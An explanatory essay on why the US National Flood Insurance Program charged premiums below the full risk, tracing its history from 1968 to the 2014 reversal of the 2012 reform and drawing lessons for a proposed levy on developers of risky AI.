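# Political pressure to underprice public catastrophe insurance, and what it predicts for a levy on AI risk

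## What a full-risk price is, and why a public insurer may charge less

Public catastrophe insurance is cover that a government sells or backs against disasters that private companies will not insure at a price most people would pay. It usually covers floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. The best-known American example is the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), created by Congress in 1968 and run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026), in *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, count 4.7 million NFIP policies covering $1.3 trillion of property. The program has charged less for many of those policies than their risk warrants. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the NFIP on its list of high-risk programs, partly because discounted premiums did not bring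 in enough to pay claims.

Proposals since 2024 would impose a comparable charge on companies that build advanced AI. This AI risk levy would be compulsory and based on the catastrophic risk each developer creates. If lawmakers price flood insurance well below the risk even though floods happen every year, how far below the risk would they set a levy for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened?

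### The price for one house

A house's expected annual loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its chance of happening that year. A house with a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that does $80,000 of damage, and a 4 percent chance of one that does $10,000, has an expected annual loss of $800 plus $400, or $1,200.

A premium of $1,200 would not be enough for an insurer, which has to pay agents and claims adjusters and will have some years far worse than the average. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) includes commissions, running costs and claims handling in a sound price, along with reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and a provision for the risk the insurer keeps. That provision guards against both bad luck and the possibility that the insurer has underestimated the losses. The part of a premium that an insurer sets aside for rare, very large losses is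 the catastrophe loading. If expenses and the catastrophe loading together add 30 percent, or $360, the full-risk premium for the house is $1,560.

Underpricing means charging less than the full-risk premium, whether through an open subsidy or because someone has underestimated the risk. At 40 percent of the full-risk premium, the owner pays $624, which is $936 too little. That proportion is realistic, since FEMA estimated in 2011 that policyholders with discounts were paying roughly 40 to 45 percent of the full-risk price. *The National Flood Insurance Program* (Van Doren 2022), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, reports that estimate. The $624 is also $576 less than the expected annual loss, so the policy would lose that much a year on average even if the insurer had no expenses.

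### Why private insurers leave and governments step in

If 10,000 such houses stand along one river and all flood together, full-risk premiums bring in $15.6 million a year. Over 100 years, on average, the insurer pays no claims in 95 years, $100 million in each of four years, and $800 million in one year. The biggest flood may come in the third year, when the insurer has collected under $50 million, so to be able to pay every claim it needs something like $800 million available from the start. If investors want 5 percent a year for tying up that money, their return alone comes to $40 million a year, more than two and a half times the premium income. Insuring 10,000 car drivers doesn't create this problem, because they crash at different times and the yearly total stays close to the average.

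Collier and colleagues write the price of catastrophe cover as the sum of expected loss, the cost of capital and "uncertainty loads", which insurers add because they cannot estimate the chance of a rare disaster precisely. Insurers are cautious because of their claims history. Florida's insured hurricane losses were more than $17 billion in 2005, nothing from 2006 to 2016, and $24 billion in 2017. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers seven times the premiums they earned in Florida in 1992, and eleven companies failed.

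Flood insurers had learned this earlier. Van Doren quotes an account of a company that began selling flood cover along the Mississippi and Missouri in 1897. Two floods in 1899 bankrupted it. Thirty fire insurers offered flood cover in the 1920s, and every responsible company had withdrawn by the end of 1928.

A private insurer needs to charge more above the average loss when losses tend to strike together. Van Doren describes a simulation by the risk researchers Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke, based on flood claims from Broward County, Florida. If claims were independent, an insurer with 100 policies would have to charge 1.51 times the average loss to have a 99 percent chance of staying solvent, and one with 200 policies would have to charge 1.34 times. A slight correlation between claims, 0.04 on a scale where 1 means they move in lockstep, raises those multiples to 2.17 and 2.10. With a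 much heavier-tailed distribution, in which the worst losses also tend to strike together, the multiples are 4.43 and 8.69, so an insurer with more customers has to charge each of them more. Van Doren doubts that real floods are quite this bad, since private reinsurers do sell flood cover to FEMA. But even the slight correlation requires a markup over the average loss well above the 30 percent in the house example.

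A government can borrow the $800 million after the flood instead of keeping it ready, and it can borrow more, at lower interest, than any insurer could. This is the core of the economic case for public cover, and Collier and colleagues build their proposal for a federal reinsurer on it. It is also why a public insurer can charge less than a private one without subsidizing anyone. If a private company wanted $4,000 to insure the house on the river and the government asked $1,560, the $2,440 difference would mostly reflect the cost of capital. People disagree about how large a catastrophe loading a government should charge, given that taxpayers still carry the risk. Underpricing here means charging less than the public insurer's own full-risk premium.

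### Who pays the missing $936, and when

For a long time nobody seems to pay for the low price. At $624 a house, the river program collects $6.24 million a year and runs a surplus in most years. If the $800 million flood comes in year 20, with no smaller floods before it, the program will have about $125 million, and someone must raise the other $675 million within months.

When a public insurer charges less than the full-risk price, taxpayers can make up the shortfall each year, other policyholders can pay more than their own risk costs, or the program can borrow and leave the bill to later policyholders or taxpayers. The National Academies' 2015 study *National Flood Insurance Pricing, Policies, and Premiums* describes the NFIP relying first on annual Treasury payments, then on a cross-subsidy from other customers, and then on heavy borrowing after the storms of 2005. Overcharging some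 customers works only while they cannot leave. Van Doren points out that private companies can now offer those customers a cheaper policy, which leaves the program with the customers it loses money on. The program may also never repay what it borrows. In 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the NFIP's debt to the Treasury, which permanently shifted the cost of past discounts to taxpayers.

### Why lawmakers keep the price low

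The discount on the river is worth $9.36 million a year to 10,000 households, or $936 each. It costs each of 100 million taxpayers about nine cents. An owner has good reason to write to a member of Congress about $936, while hardly any taxpayer will write about nine cents or even find out about it. But concentrated gains and diffuse costs alone would predict too many subsidies, since plenty of small groups want them and fail to get them.

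Visibility also helps explain why a public insurer may charge less than the full-risk price. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold gave a central place to traceable costs, which voters or firms can connect to a particular lawmaker's decision. He argues that members of Congress think ahead to how voters might react and avoid leaving a visible trail from their own vote to somebody's loss. Wikisum's *Arnold*, an anonymous set of graduate-school notes on the book, lists what makes people notice a cost: how large it is relative to what they are used to, how soon it comes, whether their neighbors feel it too, and whether someone is around to complain loudly. A jump in flood premiums meets all these conditions. It arrives by mail with a dollar figure on it, whole coastal towns receive it in the same year, and local politicians take up the complaint.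 A Treasury loan after a hurricane ten years later meets almost none of them. Congress reversed much of its 2012 flood-pricing reform in 2014, after owners had seen the new rates. Collier and colleagues think this exposure to household opinion is a reason for governments to sell reinsurance to insurers and let private companies sell the policies.

Lawmakers also know that they will pay something after a disaster whatever they charge beforehand. The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A government that always helps victims weakens their reasons to buy insurance or build somewhere safer, but a government that threatens to withhold help will not carry out the threat once the public sees the damage. Van Doren reads the NFIP as an attempt to escape the dilemma by getting people to pay in advance for help they would receive anyway. When Hurricane Diane struck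 in 1955, federal relief came to 6.2 percent of the total damage. For Tropical Storm Agnes, seventeen years later, it came to 48.3 percent. Congress kept funding relief long after the program began. GAO's *Fiscal Exposures*, a 2019 review of federal promises, counts $138 billion in supplemental appropriations to the government's main disaster fund from 2005 to 2018.

The dilemma can make a low price look fiscally prudent. Suppose the river owners would refuse to pay $1,560, go uninsured, and have Congress cover half their damage after a flood. That relief costs taxpayers an average of $600 per house per year. Selling the same owners insurance at $624 costs taxpayers $576, leaving expenses aside, and pays for all of the damage. A lawmaker who takes relief as given can therefore defend the discount as a saving. But this argument holds only for owners who would otherwise go uninsured, and a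 discount offered to everyone also goes to owners who would have paid the full price. Requiring all owners to buy insurance at the full-risk price would cost taxpayers less than either relief or the discount, but every owner could easily trace the charge to Congress.

Budget rules make it easier to charge less than the full-risk price. The federal government records most insurance on a cash basis, so premiums count as income when they arrive and claims count as spending when the government pays them. In *Budget Issues*, GAO testimony before a House budget task force, Irving (1998) described a hypothetical program that collects $1 million in its first year and expects $3 million of losses later. On a cash basis, the program reduces that year's deficit by $1 million, but it would add $2 million if the budget recorded the expected losses up front. Irving called the difference between the full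 premium and the actual one the "missing premium". At the time, about 38 percent of flood policies had subsidized rates, and Congress was appropriating nothing to cover the subsidies.

Cash accounting can distort decisions as well as hide costs. Many analysts believed that during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s it discouraged officials from closing insolvent banks, because the loss entered the budget only when they did so. In 1990 Congress addressed the equivalent problem in federal lending by requiring agencies to record a loan's estimated long-run cost when they make it, but it left insurance on a cash basis. GAO found that in 2017 the budget showed a $2.2 billion deficit for the NFIP, while the program's net position, its assets minus its liabilities, fell by $11.5 billion.

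The alternative has drawbacks, especially for disasters with little history. The Congressional Budget Office's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* describes accrual estimates, which record a cost when the government takes it on, as complex, volatile and sensitive to technical assumptions. Irving conceded much the same about insurance, where there is often too little data to know the odds. But when the government doesn't use an uncertain estimate, it usually has no estimate at all. For example, the federal government may have to cover damage from a commercial rocket accident, up to about $3.1 billion per launch in 2017. No such accident had happened, Congress had never appropriated money for one, and the Federal Aviation Administration told GAO that it had no procedure for estimating the cost.

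### Hidden subsidies, and the difference between a premium and a levy

A subsidy is open when the legislature votes money for it and the amount appears in the budget. GAO wants Congress to charge everyone the full-risk premium for flood insurance and subsidize poorer owners openly, with payments that depend on their income. The discount built into a premium is a hidden subsidy, and it goes to rich and poor owners alike.

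Even the people who set a premium may not know it is too low. In the single-house example, suppose an official puts the chance of the $80,000 flood at 1 in 400 when it is really 1 in 100. The estimated annual loss drops from $1,200 to $600, and with the same 30 percent added, the premium is $780. The owner pays half the true full-risk premium, though nobody has voted for a discount or knows that one exists. Anyone who wants a lower premium can argue for the lower estimate, and because the flood is so rare, it could take generations of records to prove them wrong.

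In return for a premium, an insurer promises to repair the owner's house, whereas a levy is a compulsory charge that need not buy the payer any cover. An NFIP customer's bill has elements of both, because Congress requires a flat surcharge on top of the premium, $25 a year for a main home and $250 for other property, to help pay for other people's discounts. GAO objects that the surcharge is unrelated to the risk of the house and that owners already paying the full-risk premium have to pay it too.

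A low flood premium helps the person whose house is in danger, but a low AI risk levy would help the company creating the danger, at the expense of whoever was harmed. The shortfall would also be harder to see. When a public insurer charges too little, it eventually owes money it does not have, and auditors can measure the debt. A government that set a levy too low and had promised victims nothing would have no debt to record, so the shortfall would come to light only after a catastrophe, when victims asked Congress for help.

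## 1968 to 2004: how flood premiums came to be set below the risk

After Hurricane Betsy hit the Gulf Coast in 1965, Congress passed its sixth law in eighteen months to widen federal disaster aid. The law also ordered a study of permanent alternatives, including insurance. Truman had proposed in 1951 that private companies sell flood insurance and the government reinsure them, but no bill passed. In 1956 Congress passed a flood insurance act at Eisenhower's request but never funded it, and the new agency closed the following year.

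According to the National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015), the Department of Housing and Urban Development argued in a 1966 study that anyone who chose to build on a floodplain should pay the full cost of insuring the building. People facing that bill would weigh it against the advantages of the site, and many would build elsewhere. Owners who had built twenty years earlier could no longer make that choice. When they built, public agencies had mapped few floodplains, and full-risk premiums on their buildings would have been extremely high.

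### The bargain of 1968 and 1973

The National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 therefore set premiums below the full-risk level for existing buildings and at that level for new ones. In return, a community had to restrict new building in its floodplain before its residents could buy any cover. New houses in the high-risk zone had to have their lowest floor at or above the level that floodwater has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. Congress expected the discount to disappear as floods, storms and age removed the older buildings. Officials thought this would take until at least 2010.

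Under the original plan, a pool of private insurers would sell the policies and share the risk, and each year the Treasury would pay the pool the difference between the discounted premiums and the full-risk ones. For the river house in the earlier example, the owner would have paid $624 and the Treasury $936. The Treasury would also reinsure the pool, in practice for free, by paying the claims in catastrophic years. This lowered premiums even for new buildings, which paid risk-based rates, because those rates no longer had to cover the very worst floods.

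The partnership lasted about a decade. The government ended the insurers' role in 1978 after a series of disputes, and FEMA took over the program from the housing department in 1979. Without the insurers' pool, the Treasury no longer had to make the yearly payment, and the program kept offering the discount without being reimbursed for it.

In the flood insurance program's first year, only four of about 20,000 flood-prone communities joined, and the program sold 16 policies. One obstacle was that mapping each community's flood zones was slow. In December 1969 Congress let communities join before they had a map, with discounted rates on every building, including new ones. In mid-1982 more than half of the participating communities were still in this "emergency" phase, though they held only about a sixth of the policies.

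The Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973 required anyone who wanted federal money, or a mortgage from a federally regulated lender, for a building in a mapped high-risk zone to buy flood insurance. The National Flood Insurance Program also cut its rates three times between 1972 and 1974. Within three years of the cuts, the number of policyholders had grown from just over 300,000 to more than a million, according to *The National Flood Insurance Program* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2017). The cuts and the mandate came too close together to tell how much of the growth came from the lower price.

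GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (1983) found that administrators had charged owners of older buildings whatever they thought those owners could afford. They had not first calculated the full-risk premium, so they could not say how large the discount was.

The supposedly full-risk rates were too low as well. The program set them in 1969 and did not raise them until January 1981, although it ran deficits throughout. All three former administrators gave GAO their reasons. The first said that he had too little experience of claims to justify an increase, and that after 1973 he was reluctant to charge more for something the law now forced people to buy. The second blamed lawsuits over the building rules and the insurers' failure to supply detailed claims data. The third, who arrived in 1978, had to deal with a change of contractor and several severe hurricanes. From 1970 to 1980 the program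 borrowed $854 million from the Treasury, close to its limit of $1 billion. GAO thought Congress had not looked into the losses partly because the program did not have to ask it regularly for money to repay the loans.

### A target taken from the program's own record

In 1981, after discussions with Congress, the administrators tied the discounted rates to past claims. Their benchmark was the average historical loss year, the average of the program's yearly claims since 1978. FEMA told GAO, for a review published in October 2008, that the change gave it a more objective standard and helped it resist outside pressure over rates. Leaving aside running costs, the method worked like this:

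1. Adjust each past year's claims for inflation and for growth in the number of policies, then take the average. This is the revenue target.
2. Estimate how much the full-risk policies will bring in.
3. Subtract that estimate from the target. The discounted policies have to bring in at least the remainder.
4. Divide the remainder among the discounted policies. FEMA officials used their judgment here, weighing the flood risk of each zone, earlier increases and the effect on policyholders.

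None of these steps involves estimating the flood risk of the older buildings. The method works tolerably well if the future resembles the past, but a few decades of catastrophe records are usually a poor guide to the future.

Suppose a program pays $300 million in claims in an ordinary year, and a great hurricane, with a 1 in 20 chance each year, adds $6 billion. The hurricane adds $300 million a year on average, so the expected annual loss is $600 million. There is a 44 percent chance that sixteen years pass without a great hurricane. The average historical loss year would then be $300 million, half the expected loss.

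If the full-risk policies bring in $200 million, enough to cover their own expected losses, the discounted policies have to bring in only $100 million to meet the target, although their expected losses are $400 million. The $300 million target is half of total expected losses, but the discounted premiums cover only a quarter of the losses on those policies. This is because the full-risk premiums are subtracted from the target first, which leaves the whole shortfall on the discounted policies. Congress had authorized a discount, but nobody had decided it should be that large.

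The method also fails when the disaster comes. If the hurricane strikes in the seventeenth year, the average rises to about $650 million, and the discounted policies must bring in $450 million instead of $100 million. FEMA faced this problem after Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005. A rate cap limited increases to an average of 10 percent a year in each risk class, and counting the 2005 losses in full would have required far larger ones. So FEMA counted only $2.1 billion of those losses, which totaled $23.2 billion after adjustment.

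The real figures were close to the invented ones. Program officials told GAO (1994) that the long-run expected loss was about twice the target. Premiums from the discounted policies covered 92 percent of those policies' claims in an average historical loss year, but only 33 percent of the claims expected over the long run. In later years FEMA aimed to collect 15 to 25 percent more than the average historical loss to allow for catastrophes. In the invented example, that would raise the target from $300 million to at most $375 million, still far short of $600 million.

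The same officials put the chance of a year with $3 billion to $4 billion of claims at 1 in 1,000, which would add at most $4 million to the expected annual loss. The gap between the target and the long-run figure was several hundred million dollars, so either it came mainly from less extreme bad years or the two estimates were inconsistent. Eleven years after GAO's report, the 2005 hurricanes left the program needing to borrow $16.8 billion.

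### The discount on older buildings

GAO reported in November 2008 that by 2007 owners of older buildings were paying, on average, 35 to 40 percent of the full-risk premium. About 1.2 million residential policies, or 23 percent of the total, had the discount. FEMA estimated that these buildings suffered as much as five times the flood damage of new ones built to the program's standards. By an estimate from the early 1990s, average losses were six times as high for older buildings below the standard, because they were about four and a half times as likely to flood and each flood did about a third more damage.

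In 2007 the average discounted policy still cost $869, while the average full-risk policy cost $378, because most full-risk buildings stood higher or in safer places. An owner paying more than twice as much as people in newer houses nearby probably did not feel subsidized. In 1994 GAO estimated that removing the discount would roughly triple premiums on the discounted buildings, to an average of about $1,100.

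The older buildings did not disappear as Congress had expected. The share of policies with a discount fell from 77 percent in 1978 to 23 percent in 2007, but only because the program sold so many policies on newer buildings. The number of discounted policies dropped from 1.09 million in 1980 to about 705,000 in 1985, while premiums were rising steeply, and then climbed back to 1.13 million in 2007. FEMA explained that people demolished old houses much more slowly than expected and that lenders were enforcing the purchase requirement more strictly. The discount also stayed with the building, so a buyer inherited it, and an owner who dropped the insurance could get it back years later at the discounted rate.

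### Low rates that nobody counted as discounts

FEMA described the other three-quarters of its policies as full-risk, but many of those owners also paid less than their own building's risk warranted. FEMA put buildings of the same type and height above the expected flood level into one national rating class. The owner of a house on a shallow floodplain paid the same rate per $100 of cover as the owner of a similar house in a steep mountain valley, where floods behave differently. FEMA had tried separate rates for each community in the early years, but found them costly and unwieldy and thought the differences in risk too small to justify them.

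GAO's state figures suggest that the differences mattered. Between 1978 and 2007, claims exceeded premiums in eleven years in Missouri and West Virginia, but in only one year in Florida. GAO acknowledged it had not allowed for differences in the mix of policies, and FEMA thought that chance and the shrinking share of discounted policies could explain the pattern. Such records can prove little, as Louisiana's shows. By the end of 2004, its policyholders had paid in $428 million more than they had received, in 2007 dollars, but three years later they had received $11.8 billion more than they had paid.

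Averaging moves costs from one policyholder to another and need not underprice the program as a whole. But the Congressional Budget Office found that from 1978 to 2004 the full-risk policies as a group brought in $10.2 billion in premiums and cost $10.7 billion in claims and expenses. GAO found a surplus of $382 million for the years up to 2003. By either estimate, these policies roughly broke even over a period without a great disaster, so they had built up almost no reserves to pay for one.

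FEMA also kept some rates low through a policy called grandfathering. When a new map moved a house into a riskier zone, the owner could often keep the old rate, and so could anyone who later bought the house. FEMA argued that people who had obeyed the old map should not pay for a danger they had not known about. It also said that it set the rate for the whole class high enough to cover the grandfathered houses, so other owners in the class made up the difference. GAO could not check this, because FEMA did not know how many such houses there were or how much they cost the program. FEMA planned to start counting new cases in May 2009.

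FEMA allowed grandfathering partly for political reasons. Its officials told GAO that they had considered the likely anger at higher rates, the extra work for insurance agents, and the chance that communities would resist new maps that brought large increases. A new map took two to three years because FEMA had to settle it with state and local governments. Owners and communities could also ask for corrections to finished maps, and by 2008 FEMA was making about 22,000 amendments and revisions a year. Many of these may have been justified, since maps are imprecise and a house on a small rise can easily end up in the wrong zone.

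In April 2008, half of the country's roughly 105,700 flood maps were at least 15 years old. FEMA objected that old maps are not always wrong, and that 68 percent of Americans already had an updated map that met or came close to its quality targets. GAO replied that FEMA had no analysis showing how many of the old maps were still accurate. There is even less evidence on appeals and delays. GAO recorded that officials expected resistance, but did not measure how often local objections kept houses in cheaper zones or how much premium the program lost as a result.

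### Policy, pressure and poor data

Congress deliberately chose to discount premiums for older buildings and to have the Treasury provide free reinsurance. It made both choices before the program had any policyholders, so lobbying by policyholders can hardly explain them. Lawmakers wanted communities to accept building rules and hoped that insurance would replace some disaster relief, and high premiums might have defeated both aims. In the early 1980s, GAO estimated that doubling the average premium would cause about 40 percent of policyholders to drop their coverage.

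Pressure is harder to document, and most of the evidence comes from officials describing what they feared. They kept rates flat after 1973, grandfathered old rates, and later said that a formula helped them resist outside demands. In 2008 GAO suggested ways to reduce the cost of the discounts. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, replied that stakeholders had not welcomed most of the changes it had proposed over the years. In 2004 Congress ordered full-risk rates for certain river and coastal properties. The department's inspector general (2009) found that FEMA still had not applied them, though this alone does not show that lobbying caused the delay.

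The 1980s are the best evidence that lobbying alone does not explain the low premiums. Starting in 1981, FEMA raised rates by 120 percent over seven years. After the number of policies fell by 10 percent between 1980 and 1982, FEMA turned to cutting cover and raising deductibles, which reduced the program's costs without raising premiums. So officials could raise premiums substantially when the program was close to its borrowing limit and the White House and Congress wanted it to pay for itself. They stopped once they had met their own target, which was about half the long-run loss.

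Some of the underpricing was plain error. In 1973 an official and a few engineers guessed the rate for zones of moderate or minimal hazard, expecting few claims. Detailed claims data that arrived in 1979 showed that these zones had claims more often than the high-risk ones. The maps had covered rivers and other main sources of flooding but ignored causes such as inadequate storm drains. The program lost more than $189 million on those zones from 1978 to 1981, over 28 percent of its deficit. Bad data may also have pushed some rates up. From 1998 to 2004, nearly half of all claim records gave the water depth as zero, often because nobody had entered it. FEMA argued that this made shallow floods look more destructive than they were and so raised rates, while GAO pointed out that nobody knew the effect on the estimates for deep floods.

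Error and policy also reinforced each other. In 1977 staff began to check the flood probabilities behind the rates, but they stopped before finishing. FEMA last adjusted those probabilities in the early 1980s and was still using them in 2008. GAO concluded that the program had little reason to study its long-term exposure to rare, severe floods, because it did not have to keep its risk within its ability to pay.

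### Why the shortfall stayed hidden

In 1988 FEMA announced that the program was self-supporting. Its income covered its expenses and the average historical loss year for the first time, which met the standard FEMA had chosen. Congress had stopped appropriating money for the program after 1986, and from 1987 to 1993 it paid its claims without borrowing. The Academy of Actuaries says that the program's lack of a catastrophic year before 2005 gave a "false sense of its financial solidity".

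The program's recorded losses were much smaller than the shortfall in its premiums. From 1978 to 2004, a period of historically low flooding, the program lost $2 billion, and Congress wrote off about $1.2 billion of its debt. FEMA estimated that in fiscal year 1991 alone, discounted policies brought in $780 million less than full-risk premiums would have if the same people had bought them. This shortfall did not appear in any budget because the program used cash accounting.

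GAO warned Congress in a 1994 report that claims and expenses would inevitably exceed the program's funds in some years, and that a catastrophic year would exhaust even the program's power to borrow. GAO repeated the warning in testimony in 1999 and 2001. But it could not say when the catastrophe would come, and fixing the problem would have immediately raised premiums for more than a million households. The floods of 1993 cost $984 million, more than twice the losses in the average historical loss year, and the program got through them with a $100 million loan. The program had repaid its loans with interest by the time Congress took it up again in 2004.

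## 2005 to 2014: Hurricane Katrina, the 2012 reform and its reversal

Between 1968 and August 2005, the NFIP paid about $14.6 billion in claims. Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma then struck within two months, and FEMA expected them to cost the program about $23 billion, according to GAO's *Challenges for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2006). Katrina alone cost over $1 billion more than all earlier claims combined, according to FEMA testimony cited in Claims Journal (2008).

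At the time the program could borrow up to $1.5 billion from the Treasury. FEMA thought the program, with an income of about $2 billion a year, could repay that much in three to five years. Congress raised the limit to $18.5 billion in November 2005 and to nearly $20.8 billion the following March, and the program borrowed about $17 billion. By October 2008 the interest was $730 million a year, and FEMA was borrowing more to pay it. GAO thought it unlikely that the program would ever repay the whole debt.

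### How much of 2005 to count

FEMA had counted only $2.1 billion of the 2005 losses in the average that set the discounted premiums, leaving out $21.1 billion. Spread over the 28 years from 1978 to 2005, the omitted losses come to about $750 million a year, and under FEMA's method the discounted policies would have had to cover all of it. There were about 1.2 million of these policies, so each would have needed to bring in roughly $630 more, on top of an average premium of $869. That increase of more than 70 percent would have been far above the rate cap.

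Counting only $2.1 billion of 2005's $23.2 billion in losses over a 28-year period implies that such a year happens about once in 300 years. FEMA never made that estimate, but counting the losses in full would have implied that such a year happens once in 28 years, which nobody could show either.

The same uncertainty affected the policies that FEMA called full-risk. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had found these policies close to breaking even up to 2004. With 2005 and 2006 included, they had brought in $12.6 billion and cost $24.2 billion since 1978. CBO still would not say that the current rates were too low, because FEMA had raised them over the years and the odds of another year like 2005 were uncertain. FEMA added a safety margin of 10 percent to these rates in high-risk areas and 20 percent on high-risk coasts. But many of its maps were out of date, and climate change had probably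 made its estimates of flood frequency too low.

Estimates of the open discounts varied too. FEMA put the lost premium at $750 million a year in January 2006, and CBO put it at $1.3 billion in 2009. In December 2014 GAO estimated that the program had lost $16 billion to $25 billion from 2002 to 2013, or $11 billion to $17 billion after subtracting the extra expenses that higher premiums would have brought. The program's debt was about $24 billion by then, so the discounts could account for roughly half to 70 percent of it if every owner had kept the policy at the full price, which is unlikely. GAO stressed that nobody could measure the true figure, because FEMA had never collected the flood-risk information it needed to price all of the discounted buildings.

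### Seven years to a reform

A House bill of 2007 would have let premiums rise by up to 25 percent a year, starting in 2011, on the riskiest and most heavily subsidized vacation and second homes. In Claims Journal's *Flood Insurance Reform Stalls in Congress* (2007), Representative Barney Frank dismissed questions about the flood insurance program's debt, calling it a loan from one government agency to another. Robert Hunter, who had worked in the Ford and Carter administrations, replied that taxpayers would pay it. The bill stalled, the program's authorization ran out in September 2008, and Congress kept the program going with short extensions.

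In April 2011 Judy Biggert, a Republican from the Chicago suburbs, introduced a bill to phase in full-risk rates. It also let a community ask FEMA to suspend the requirement to buy flood insurance for up to three years. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), FEMA was then telling homeowners that new maps had put them in high-risk zones where they had to buy insurance. The House passed the bill 406 to 22 that July. A year later Congress enacted a version of it as part of a much larger law on highways and student loans.

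Free-market think tanks, government watchdogs, environmental organizations and insurance lobbyists backed the reform, a combination Earth Island Journal called unlikely. Budget hawks disliked the debt, and environmentalists disliked a discount that encouraged building on floodplains. The owners who would pay more played no comparable part in the campaign.

### What the 2012 act changed

On July 6, 2012, President Obama signed the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act, named for Biggert and Maxine Waters, a Los Angeles Democrat. At the end of that year, 1,075,248 of the program's 5.6 million policies had a discount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Efforts to Delay the Gradual Elimination of Flood Insurance Premium Subsidies* (2014). The act treated these discounted policies very differently from one another. It also ended grandfathering, which had let buildings keep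 their old rates after remapping.

| Policies | Number | 2012 act | 2014 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes, businesses and buildings with severe repeated losses | 252,851 | Up 25 percent a year until they reach the full-risk rate | No change |
| Main homes with a discount | 578,312 | Discount lasts until the owner sells or lets the policy lapse, then the full-risk rate at once | Buyers can inherit the discount; rates rise 5 to 15 percent a year |
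| Discounted condominiums and other multifamily buildings | 244,085 | Discount stays until FEMA works out how to remove it | Rates rise 5 to 15 percent a year |
| Grandfathered policies | About 715,000 expected to be affected in 2014 | Full-risk rate phased in over five years | Grandfathering restored |

Only about a quarter of the discounted policies faced automatic yearly increases. (Elsewhere, CRS gives a figure of 438,000 for businesses, second homes and repeated-loss buildings, and does not explain the difference.) Congress had good reason to single out buildings with repeated losses. CBO found that buildings with at least two sizable claims in ten years accounted for 2 percent of current policies but about 12 percent of all claims since 1978. The program had made six or more payments on each of about 10,000 buildings.

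Owners of main homes could keep the discount for as long as they kept the house and the policy, but it now disappeared when they sold. Suppose a one-story house stands four feet below the expected flood level and has the maximum cover, $250,000 on the building and $100,000 on the contents. Under FEMA's October 2013 rates, the full-risk premium was $10,723 a year. If the owner had been paying $1,220, about the average for discounted buildings in ordinary high-risk zones, a buyer would have to pay about $9,500 a year more. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying that much every year is equivalent to paying $190,000 now, so the sale price could fall by roughly that amount. This could be most of the owner's equity, even if the owner's own premium had hardly changed.

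Slightly higher houses were much cheaper to insure. The same house would have cost $1,812 to insure with its floor at the expected flood level, and $929 with its floor one foot above that level. The act could therefore ruin one seller and barely affect neighbors whose houses stood a few feet higher.

### Rates rose before anyone knew who could pay

FEMA had never used elevation to set premiums for the older buildings, so most owners had never needed to measure it. To get a full-risk price, they now needed an elevation certificate, a surveyor's record of how the lowest floor compares with the expected flood level. Neither FEMA nor Congress could say beforehand how many owners would face a $10,000 bill and how many a $1,000 one.

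Congress had expected that some households would struggle. The act ordered FEMA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences comparing the discounts with full-risk premiums plus vouchers for people who could not afford them. FEMA's report was due 270 days after the act, at the beginning of April 2013. The academy's committee began the first phase, which covered only the study's design, on January 30, 2014. By then FEMA had raised rates twice, in January and October 2013.

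The Mississippi Insurance Department sued FEMA on September 16, 2013, arguing that FEMA had to finish the affordability study before setting new rates. Alabama, Louisiana, Florida and Massachusetts supported the suit. FEMA replied that Congress had told it to raise the rates and that the court had no power to force FEMA or the academy to finish the study. The act had set separate timetables for the study and the rate increases, and FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, also told Congress that the increases did not depend on the study.

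GAO found that FEMA had not checked its contractor's or software vendors' changes to the rating system before the October 2013 rates took effect. Some policyholders paid inaccurate rates, and the full extent of the errors went unnoticed for nearly a year. GAO could not use the premium data to compare the old rates with the new ones.

### The reversal, from June 2013 to March 2014

The House first moved to stop the reform before most of the increases had begun. On June 5, 2013, it voted 281 to 146 for an amendment by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana to keep FEMA from spending its budget on ending the discounts (League of Conservation Voters, *Flood Insurance Reform*, 2013). FEMA had by then raised rates only on second homes. Two other Louisianans, Representative Cedric Richmond and Senator Mary Landrieu, introduced bills to delay the increases.

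On October 1, 2013, FEMA began the 25 percent increases on businesses and on buildings with repeated losses. It also began charging the full-risk rate at renewal on houses that had changed hands since July 2012. Four weeks later Waters, whose name was on the 2012 act, led 95 members of Congress in introducing a bill to block much of the act, according to ProPublica's list of press statements. The Republican sponsor was Michael Grimm of Staten Island, which Hurricane Sandy had flooded a year earlier.

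Hurricane Sandy spread opposition to the act beyond the Gulf Coast. It struck less than four months after Obama signed the act, which removed the discount from any building that suffered damage worth more than half its value. Some owners in New York and New Jersey therefore had to rebuild and face a full-risk premium at the same time. The storm also pushed up the program's debt, and Congress raised the borrowing limit to about $30.4 billion in January 2013. Although Katrina had given lawmakers a reason to raise premiums, Sandy created a large group of sympathetic people who could not pay them.

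Owners' groups such as Stop FEMA Now, which began in New Jersey, campaigned against the increases. Business and civic leaders in New Orleans organized the Coalition for Sustainable Flood Insurance. The National Association of Realtors and the National Association of Home Builders joined them, since high premiums make houses harder to sell. In the House debate, one member warned that owners were stranded because they could neither pay the premium nor find a buyer who would (Congressional Record, 2014).

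Congress first acted through a spending law, which Obama signed on January 17, 2014. For the rest of the fiscal year, it barred FEMA from working to end grandfathering, but it did not reverse increases that had already taken effect. At the end of January the Senate passed a bill sponsored by Robert Menendez of New Jersey, by 67 votes to 32. It would have delayed several of the increases until six months after FEMA had both proposed an affordability plan and certified that its mapping method was sound. Some people estimated that this would take about four years.

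Budget rules made the delay look cheap. CBO estimated that a similar bill would make the program borrow and spend $900 million more by 2018. But because of the borrowing limit, any extra borrowing now would leave less for later, so CBO recorded no net cost through 2024. CBO expected FEMA to pay claims late once the limit was reached, which meant that people with flooded houses would wait for their money.

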